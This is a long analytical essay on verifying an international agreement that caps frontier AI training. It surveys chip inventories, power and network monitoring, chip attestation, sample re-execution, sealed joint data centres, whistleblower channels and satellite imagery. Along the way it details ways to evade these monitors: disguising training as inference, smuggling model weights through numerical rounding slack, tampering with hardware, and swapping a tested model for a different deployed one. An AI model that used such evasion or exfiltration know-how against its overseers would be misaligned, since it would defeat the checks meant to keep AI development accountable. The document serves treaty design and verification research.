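The simplest way to keep inspectors away from military secrets is to keep military work out of the places they inspect. Rockets show how much this can help. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but could not tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. It asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets, now larger, still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to this difference and not to better satellites. Both governments had separated the rockets for their own reasons, since silos protected missiles from attack and space missions needed bigger boosters.

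Under a plan it announced in 2006 to win access to foreign nuclear technology, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014 and kept the other eight outside for its strategic programme. The IAEA concluded for 2024 that the safeguarded items in India had remained in peaceful use. Critics of the plan worried that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, which safeguards could not prevent. Similarly, if China bought foreign chips for its commercial data centres, it could send more of its domestic chips to the army.

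For AI, separation would mean that armies use only their own buildings, with their own staff and power supply, and that commercial data centres take no military work. Inspectors could then examine the commercial sites more freely. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices. But the military buildings would still need a quota and monitors at the gate, because separation would make it clearer where violations could be hidden without reducing how much could be hidden there.

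### Fusion in China, contracts in the United States

China cannot separate civilian from military sites while military-civil fusion remains its policy, because the policy aims for civilian and military bodies to share facilities. Beijing could exempt a few dozen of the largest data centres, but it would have to give up much of what it gains from commercial suppliers, and the United States could not easily check that a cloud company had no army customers.

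Fusion makes the quota harder to implement without ruling it out. The army would have to move its secret work from suppliers' computers into a few marked buildings, or accept managed access wherever that work stayed. Fusion affects full coverage least, because the secretariat counts all chips and runs regardless of the customer. It still makes full coverage more burdensome by adding sites where the host wants to conceal something.

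The United States has no strategy of that name, but its contracts produce a similar mixture of civilian and military use. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In 2025 it signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. The same year, the Energy Department chose four federal sites where private companies could build AI data centres. One of them, Savannah River, also supplies tritium for nuclear warheads, so a Chinese inspector counting chips there would have to enter a nuclear weapons site.

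American rules already keep secret and top secret cloud services on dedicated equipment, cut off from the public internet. Separating military from civilian computing would therefore require much less change from Washington than from Beijing, so American negotiators might well propose it. Chinese negotiators could answer that separation misses the most important military asset. A laboratory trains a model once, on a commercial cluster, and then supplies it to both offices and armed forces, so inspectors would learn nothing about the training run from the building where the Pentagon runs its copy. Under the reference agreement, the laboratory has to declare that run in any case. However, either government could still exempt a commercial run because its army will use the result, and the agreement would have to forbid this explicitly.

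## Checking computation and model tests without relying on the developer's word

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, and monitors at the gate can keep more from entering, but neither measure shows what the chips have computed. The developer knows, but its government can dictate what it reports. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, concludes that developers' reports do not remove the need for outside verification. Engineers are therefore trying to get evidence of the computation directly from the machines.

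### From chips to operations

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A chip's speed is the most operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, which is below 100 per cent because a chip spends much of a training run waiting for data. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, about the top speed of Nvidia's H100. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. It does about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and takes about 331 days to reach the reference agreement's threshold of 10^27.

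The earlier figure of 116 days for a cluster of this size assumed that every chip worked at full speed. Inspectors should keep that assumption when they decide which sites to watch, because no operator can do better. They can even use it to clear a site without any records. Since 100,000 chips can do at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, they cannot have completed a forbidden run on their own in that time. To estimate how many operations the chips actually did, inspectors need to know the utilisation, which only the operator knows unless somebody measures it. The agreement must also define which operations count, because the same chip does more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers.

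At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster draws 150 megawatts and uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 331 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster that draws fifteen times as much power can hardly stay secret, so the difficulty is finding out what it is doing.

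*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done and the other side checks parts of it. The site passes if the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Errors add up, as they do in chip inventories. Five million chips at 35 per cent utilisation perform 5.5 × 10^28 operations a year, so a 10 per cent error could hide five forbidden runs.

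### The methods and their adversary

The table lists the main methods. "Inference" means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the host reveals | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Serial numbers, seals, camera pictures | An inventory | Size and layout of the site | Usable now |
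| Power sensors | Current in a cable | An alarm if the pattern resembles undeclared training | When the site is busy | Tested on single chips, modelled for data centres |
| Network taps | All traffic in and out | Short fingerprints of the traffic | The amount and timing of traffic, unless smoothed | Designed, with parts on sale |
| Narrow links | A limit on traffic between groups of chips | No record, only a physical obstacle to training | Layout of the network | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
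| Signed records from chips | The chip's secret key and its software | A signed statement of what software it loaded | Which software runs there | On sale for single chips, but not as a meter of operations |
| Re-running a sample | Model weights, data and code for the sampled work | A match or a mismatch | Everything in the sample, to whoever re-runs it | Tested for inference, early for training |
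| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same records, which never leave the host | A proof that anyone can check | Only the claim proved | Too slow for the largest models |
| Jointly checked data centre | Secret records of the sampled work | A verdict | The verdict | Pilots with a few servers |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the government being checked conspires with all its companies to cheat, and that the government doing the checking conspires with its own companies to steal secrets. This is a sensible assumption for a treaty, given what Chinese and American law allow. A state can put its own people in the building, alter equipment on its way there and instruct the staff. But a state that wants to cheat and remain in the agreement has to defeat every check every time,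 because a single failure would expose it.

### Counting, sealing and wiping chips

Visiting inspectors can count chips without any new technology. They can also install cameras and seal or switch off chips that the operator declares idle. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because many small data centres may be able to act together as a large one.

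A chip inventory can only be as accurate as its starting count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The two governments could trace many more with sales records and legal powers, but they would start with a gap far larger than the one per cent error that could already hide a forbidden run.

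A hostile state gains most from chips that never entered the inventory, because no camera covers them. Cheating inside a declared building would be harder, since the state would have to move large numbers of chips past cameras and seals. In addition to seals, Cankaya wants guards or sensors on site and random inspections in which either side may take a component to a laboratory.

Inspectors could also wipe a cluster's memory by filling it with random data, then requesting random pieces of that data and timing the replies. If the replies are correct and fast, the memory has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. The technique is at an early experimental stage. If inspectors wiped a cluster every few weeks, anyone conducting an undeclared training run would have to move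 the partly trained model out of the cluster before each wipe and back in afterward, and the network monitors could detect those transfers.

### Listening to the electricity supply

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls regularly. Inference produces a different pattern. A sensor clamped around a power cable can detect these patterns without connecting to the computers or copying any data.

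Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. They then made 680 more recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference, and some of the disguises worked.

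*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short intervals that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the software detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

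It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of a site's 32,000 chips had its own sensor with the same error rate, the site would produce more than 3,600 false alarms an hour. The software would have to combine the readings, for example by ignoring alarms that come from only a few chips. That should work well, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tried it on that scale.

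A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install and guard. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a passive meter outside the operator's control can detect training in which the chips work in step, and hiding such training from the meter takes substantial resources. The evidence comes from a simulated data centre, not a real one.

The state owns the building and the cables, so it has more ways to disturb the signal than a company would. It can also influence the calibration, because under a treaty the recordings of permitted work would come from its own machines. Kimpson warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine the method, so inspectors would have to be present when they are made. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses chips' built-in readings to detect training. This saves the cost of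 sensors, but the state could tamper with the software that supplies the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) avoids that software by timing test calculations on the chip, although its signals are only statistical indications that a chip is busy.

### Network taps and narrow links

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre that trains or runs models. The tap copies the traffic and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the content. Of what the tap records, only the hashes leave the site. The operator has to keep the original data, and the other side may later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator fails the check if it cannot produce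 data that matches the hash.

The device has to be safe for the host as well. An optical splitter, a piece of fused glass with no electronics, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device forwards data at fixed times so neither side can signal through delays. The components exist, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades, but no one has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated part of it in software.

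They also calculated that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so a checker has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, and a cheat could hide information in those differences. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips constantly serving customers could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer each time would remove most of this leak, and some developers already use it.

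A tap at the boundary makes it hard to take out the results of a secret calculation, but does not detect the calculation itself. The other side needs power sensors or compute accounting to detect it. A state can also carry a finished model out on a drive, so taps are of little use unless somebody also checks the people who enter and leave.

Scher and Thiergart propose making forbidden training impractical at sites that claim to do only inference. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than is needed to send a model's answers to customers. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips and require low-bandwidth links between groups. One such group, running at full speed, would need about 250 years to reach 10^27 operations. However, researchers are learning to train across distant groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. A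 link that is too slow for training today may be fast enough in two years, so the limit would need regular testing. The method also cannot work at sites that are allowed to train.

### Signed records from chips

Many recent processors can make a signed record of the software they are running, called an attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys, so an outsider can check that a genuine chip produced the record and compare the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on. The chip can also create an enclave, a protected area whose memory it encrypts so that even the building's owner cannot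 read it.

None of this counts computing operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip meters, hardware off-switches and proofs of how a model was trained among the mechanisms that a treaty needs most and that still require research. Existing enclaves also work poorly with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

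An enclave protects its user as long as the chipmaker and the owner of the computers do not conspire. A company renting a server can reasonably rely on that, but a treaty partner cannot, because a government can give orders to both. Beijing and Washington would each have to trust records signed by the other's chipmaker, Nvidia for American data centres and Huawei for Chinese ones. Records from Nvidia chips in China would be more convincing to Washington, since Beijing does not control Nvidia. But Beijing does control the buildings that house those chips, and current designs offer limited protection against an expert with physical access.

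A state could also tamper with chips before delivery. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour during manufacture without adding circuits or changing its layout, which makes the alteration nearly impossible to find. Cankaya notes that specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He therefore advises giving up on a mutually trusted AI chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think secure features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but agree that both these features and outside monitoring devices can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

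### Re-running a random sample

Suppose a laboratory says that it used its chips in March to train a particular model, and that it saved copies of the weights at intervals. The other side picks a stretch between two copies at random, and a separate computer repeats the training with the same data and code. If the result matches the next saved copy, this confirms that part of the declaration. Inference is easier to check, because the computer only has to reproduce one answer to one question.

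The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of false work the other side wants to detect, not on the size of the data centre. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's proposal, gives the rule of thumb that after 300 random checks without a mismatch, one can be 95 per cent sure that less than one per cent of the work is false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would expose a false share of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent probability. In a country with five million chips, 0.1 per cent is the work of 5,000 chips, which would need more than six years at full speed to complete a forbidden run. A few thousand checks a year could therefore be enough for a whole country, provided the sample came from a complete record of what all the chips did.

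A state trying to cheat would focus on keeping work out of the record, since inspectors can only sample work that was recorded. Re-running a sample of the work therefore depends on taps, power sensors and inventories to show that the record is complete.

The checks also have to be repeatable. Computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, and if a checker ignores small differences, a cheat can hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much could be hidden this way on four openly available models. For one of them, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the model's output to smuggle out secrets. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.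 The estimate of less than three days by Cankaya and colleagues assumes the same leak rate but a far busier site, so the largest data centres need the strictest checks.

Training takes much more computing to repeat. Re-running a thousandth of a 10^27-operation training run would take 1,000 chips about 33 days at 35 per cent utilisation. An exact match may also require the same type of chips in the same arrangement, which under typical conditions could mean using the whole data centre for the check. New methods for training in separate groups make narrow links less effective, but *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that they may make re-running easier, because a checker could repeat the work of a single group.

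### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show an outsider that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint, without the weights leaving its servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself. Research groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and proofs that keep pace with the largest models are now plausible within some years. Other groups are working on proofs of how much computation went into training.

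Such proofs are especially attractive for a treaty because the other side can check them on its own computer, without trusting the host's chips, building or staff. But a proof covers only the calculation the host chooses to present. The host could prove something true about one model while running another, unless the proof refers to fingerprints that a tap had already recorded. Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible successor to a jointly checked data centre, which engineers could build sooner.

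### A sealed room with three computers

Repeating a laboratory's work requires its weights, data and code, so neither the other side nor the secretariat can do this on its own premises. It should be done in the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Cankaya's design puts a small version, possibly no larger than three racks, inside the host's own building, and nobody needs to trust a computer made by a rival.

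The room holds at least three sets of machines. The host trusts one, the other side trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. The other side sends in the fingerprints it wants to check over a one-way cable, and the host supplies the data behind them. Each set of machines confirms that the data match the fingerprints, repeats the calculation and checks whether the work complied with the agreement. The machines then compare results. If the results match, the verdict goes to both governments. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and people investigate.

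A dishonest machine could leak one bit each time it caused a false disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Small leaks matter more here than elsewhere in the data centre because the rival's machine works directly on the host's secrets, but a few racks are much easier to guard than a whole building. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

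At first, a mismatch will usually have an innocent cause, such as a software error. The two sides would need long trials to learn how often each kind of error occurs, and a fixed procedure for deciding when an explanation is no longer credible. Without these, a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction.

Small trials have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps and re-running on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed of two servers, with 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute's own experts attack the system, following a test plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and will publish the results even if the system fails. Such a test is much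 stronger evidence than a developer's own demonstration. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of no more than 10 per cent.

Lucid says that the system is not fit for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up. Sixteen chips are one two-thousandth the size of the smallest site that the reference agreement would inspect. Lucid also cites a status report in which Amodo rates the security of the re-running computers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track".

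Another gap is the lack of Chinese participation. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, written after a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, reported that mainland China had essentially no researchers working on treaty verification for AI. Beijing is unlikely to admit equipment it had no part in designing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could do research that both trust, and conclude that workable arrangements still need testing and talks with authorities and industry.

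### Was the tested model the one in use?

A developer could test a cautious version of its model and release a different one. To rule this out, the other side needs evidence that the tested weights are the ones used to serve real users, and a hash of the weights can provide it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer loads its model into an enclave and the tester loads the test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. This record goes into a public log. When the model later serves users, it runs in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that the user can check.

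The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three tests. It had to use ordinary processors, which made it about 100 times slower than a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. The team also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. They expect GPUs with enclaves to cut the cost greatly.

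In November 2026 Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave on an H100, using secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, supplied the questions, and AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, judged the answers. The method is meant to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the testers. The protection slows the calculation by less than five per cent. The main burden was legal agreements and reviewing each other's code.

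The trial still required trust in Google. Part of Google's code was proprietary, so nobody could check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what was running. That may satisfy a testing institute that works with Google, but a Chinese inspector would be relying on an American lab, cloud provider and chipmaker, all of which answer to the US government. The trial's model also fitted on one chip, whereas a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need at least 13 H100s.

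Users cannot yet make the comparison for the leading commercial models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google does not offer enclaves for ordinary access to Gemini, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to a particular set of weights. Laboratories also have reason to want this, because it would help them detect insider tampering.

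If the two governments do not trust each other's chips, they can use the sealed room instead. The other side picks real answers at random from the traffic the taps fingerprinted, and the machines in the room regenerate them using the weights the developer tested. If the answers match, users were getting the tested model.

Even when the weights match, a model can do much more if its operator gives it better tools, different instructions or more time to reason, or removes the filters that block dangerous requests. The signed record should therefore include the settings and software around the model. Updates are also a problem, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash. Schnabl and colleagues solve part of this by having an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original. For other changes, the agreement would have to say when a developer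 must repeat the tests.

These methods can show that a public service uses the tested model, but they cannot rule out a second copy on machines that send no records.

### When operations stop measuring danger

The number of computing operations is only a proxy for danger, and Baker and colleagues point out that deciding whether a technical rule serves its purpose requires separate analysis.

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^27 operations with about 1.2 × 10^25, which 10,000 chips could perform in about 41 days. Satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the necessary computation shrinks. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive but still works, because inspectors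 track each chip individually.

Lowering the threshold would cover dangerous models trained with less computation, but it would also multiply the sites to be checked. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a cluster of 3,200 chips could complete a forbidden run in a year while drawing only about five megawatts. The two governments would do better to schedule a yearly review of the threshold than to fix it in a treaty that takes years to amend.

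The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and its developer adjusts the weights according to the results. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take a large share of the computation. If the agreement counted only the adjustments, a developer could do most of the computation without it counting toward the threshold. The agreement should count all computation used to make the new weights, including the attempts.

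Limits on training runs would not account for what a finished model gains by reasoning for longer, or what many copies achieve by working together. Cankaya therefore considers totals of training computation too coarse a measure and wants evidence that could identify every calculation. Governments would be much slower to accept that, because it would expose everyday use of AI to foreign scrutiny, as well as the development of new models. The reference agreement already obliges states to declare data centres based on what they could do, so each side would know roughly how many copies of a model the other could run, but not what those copies were working on.

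## Evidence from employees and from intelligence agencies

Sensors and signed records can show how much a declared cluster has computed, but not the purpose of the work, and they provide no information about clusters without sensors. The people who ordered, built or ran an undeclared project know that it exists and what it is for. A foreign government can try to learn from them through interviews and reporting channels if the host government allows it, or through espionage if it does not.

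Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers have listed for well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. These lists leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project might need far fewer engineers, but people would still have to approve it, obtain the chips and run the data centre.

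### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that N people know about an undeclared training run, and that each has the same small chance p of revealing it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that the secret lasts the year is

(1 − p)^N

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the probability that it lasts the year is about 97 per cent when 30 people know it, 75 per cent when 287 do and 29 per cent when 1,254 do. Nobody has measured this chance for secret AI projects, so these figures only illustrate the effect of numbers. Shorter projects are more likely to stay secret. If 1,254 people learned of a 39-day training run on the day it began, there would be an 87 per cent chance that it finished before anyone revealed it.

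The formula assumes that people decide independently, but their decisions are linked because they pass the same vetting, fear the same police and hear the same arguments for the project. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole staff is completely loyal, and otherwise p is 0.2 per cent. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that the secret survives a year among 1,254 people rises from 29 to 54 per cent. A state can also reduce N by telling most of the staff a false story.

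*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent had moral motives, and 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, so security vetting does not prevent all leaks. But the sample includes only people who spoke up successfully, mostly in the United States, so it cannot show how often others stay silent, especially in China.

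The cases also suggest that whistleblowers would usually report too late to give warning. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years, whereas a training run may take 39 days.

Employees may also have weaker moral motives to report violations under the reference agreement than under a ban on dangerous AI. An engineer who thinks a model could kill people has a strong reason to report it, but an engineer who knows only that the government failed to announce a large run may think the secrecy is justified.

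### Interviews, and who sits in the room

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a plant's staff, but a representative of the state attends and may object to questions that seem irrelevant. This arrangement works for tracing a chemical such as thiodiglycol, but not for asking an engineer whether the government has ordered a secret project.

UN inspectors in Iraq had stronger rights. In November 2002 the Security Council allowed them to interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, inside or outside the country. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry, Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 430 key technical staff, and the agency interviewed 17 people of its own choosing. At first the interviewees refused to speak without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording so they could prove to the authorities what they had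 said. Only two spoke in private without a recording.

The inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles did little better. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the UN's terms (CNN, 2003). He thought undue influence was hard to rule out inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left Iraq 11 days after he spoke, just before the American-led invasion.

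After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. So the witnesses who had refused to speak privately were afraid, but they were not hiding such weapons. Where people fear their own government, an inspector should treat a refusal as weak evidence of a breach. The interviews were still worthwhile, because the IAEA said most of them had significantly improved its understanding.

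Inspectors should choose which employees to interview, but they would probably start from a list that the company or its government wrote. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them, whereas *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sponsoring such research. An unreliable detector would be worse than none, because a trained liar could pass the test and gain the inspectors' trust.

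### Hussein Kamel's defection

One defector can achieve more than years of inspections. Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. According to Taylor's *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, more than four years of inspections before then had revealed little of substance about Iraq's germ weapons, although suspicions were high.

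According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq then withdrew its biological declaration, admitted a far larger programme that included finished weapons, and handed over documents that Kamel had supposedly hidden on a chicken farm. The IAEA's report to the United Nations (1995) mentions hundreds of thousands of pages on the nuclear programme. In 1991, Iraq had said that it had only researched the nerve agent VX in the laboratory. In 1996 it declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to the United Nations' *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), though inspectors had already found evidence of a larger programme by 1995.

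A defector can prompt disclosures even before he talks. Inspectors received the farm documents on 20 August, and UNSCOM's *Note for the File* dates their meeting with Kamel to the evening of 22 August. The Iraqi government made its largest disclosures because it feared what he would say, and it could blame him for the concealment. The commission was still convinced that Iraq was holding back some of the most important documents.

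Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. US Secretary of State Colin Powell left this out when he cited the defection before the Security Council in February 2003. Powell also described mobile germ-weapon laboratories, largely on the word of an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made them up. A government can therefore mislead by quoting a truthful defector selectively, and an offer of asylum can attract people who invent their testimony. Inspectors should use testimony to decide where to look and accuse a state only when they have found evidence there.

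### A safe place to talk

A Chinese or American engineer could not safely use email to report a secret training run, because the state may have compromised the computer. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors secure a building near the laboratory and that the company regularly send relevant employees there. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a whistleblower would not stand out.

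If 1,000 employees each visited for half an hour every three months, the interviews would take only 2,000 hours a year, about one person's full-time work. However, only about 43 per cent of the employees would visit during a 39-day run.

An employee can help verify a commitment without knowing about a breach. In the same proposal, an engineer reads the company's declarations about his own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see. If the company has declared that a project used 20,000 chips in March and he knows it used 5,000, he can report the difference. The questions would stay within an agreed scope, and nobody could hand over code or model weights. The inspectors accepted a similar limit with Kamel. Reuters (1995) reported that their chairman, Rolf Ekéus, said the conversation had left out Iraq's legitimate security interests.

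Existing secrecy laws in both countries would make this scheme unworkable, and no US whistleblower law protects someone who gives classified information to a foreign government. Both states would have to legalise one narrow disclosure to the secretariat, limited to the existence, location and approximate size of an undeclared training run or computing cluster. Neither state could then lawfully punish someone for making that report, even if it had classified the project.

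A change in the law would help American engineers, who could defend themselves in open court, more than Chinese ones. Either government could also keep the staff of a secret project off the visiting list or question employees when they returned. Baker and colleagues want companies to be able to ask their employees whether inspectors pressed them for trade secrets, but a security service could use the same conversation to find out who had talked. Baker and colleagues concede that strict compartmentalisation and loyal staff might defeat all the measures they propose.

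Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the US financial regulator does when it pays them 10 to 30 per cent. A state that breaks a treaty pays no fine, so the money would have to come from a fund. They also suggest US visas for foreign informants. China would see that as a way to poach its engineers, and it could punish relatives who stayed behind. Asylum in a third country that builds no frontier models would look less like poaching. Protection also has to last. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and relatives killed him within days.

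### Watching from outside

National technical means, a state's own intelligence tools, do not require the host's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes possible ways to evade the methods in the first four rows of the table.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
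| Electricity use | A large load that barely changes between day and night | Build inside a power station |
| Customs records | Chips that never reached a declared site | Use older or domestic chips |
| Payments | Large purchases of chips and equipment | Buy through shell companies |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, plans and names | Use couriers and isolated networks |

For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. A disconnected smuggled chip will not reply, which shows that something is wrong but not where the chip is. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The method also favours Washington,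 which can require it of American chipmakers that sell abroad.

### What satellites can and cannot establish

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise a data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They estimate its power supply by counting the fans. Four times out of five, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that seems to hold 32,000 chips might therefore hold from 23,000 to 45,000, even if the analysts know the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that its database, which consists mostly of American sites, covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so a government could find at least this much.

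Images are useful for exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its owner's announcements. The owner said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from that month show unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre, which had been offered permits for 15.

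Small or hidden sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellites rests on a test in which software found every larger data centre in a sample of images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If a state hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the largest of these could finish a forbidden training run within a year.

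Heat and electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but a satellite cannot show which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one at all. Epoch AI often cannot establish which company uses a building, because rental contracts are secret. Outside observation can therefore contradict a state's declaration of its data centres, but hardly ever its declaration of training runs. Intercepted messages or a human source could identify the model, but no treaty partner can count on having either.

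### Promises not to hide

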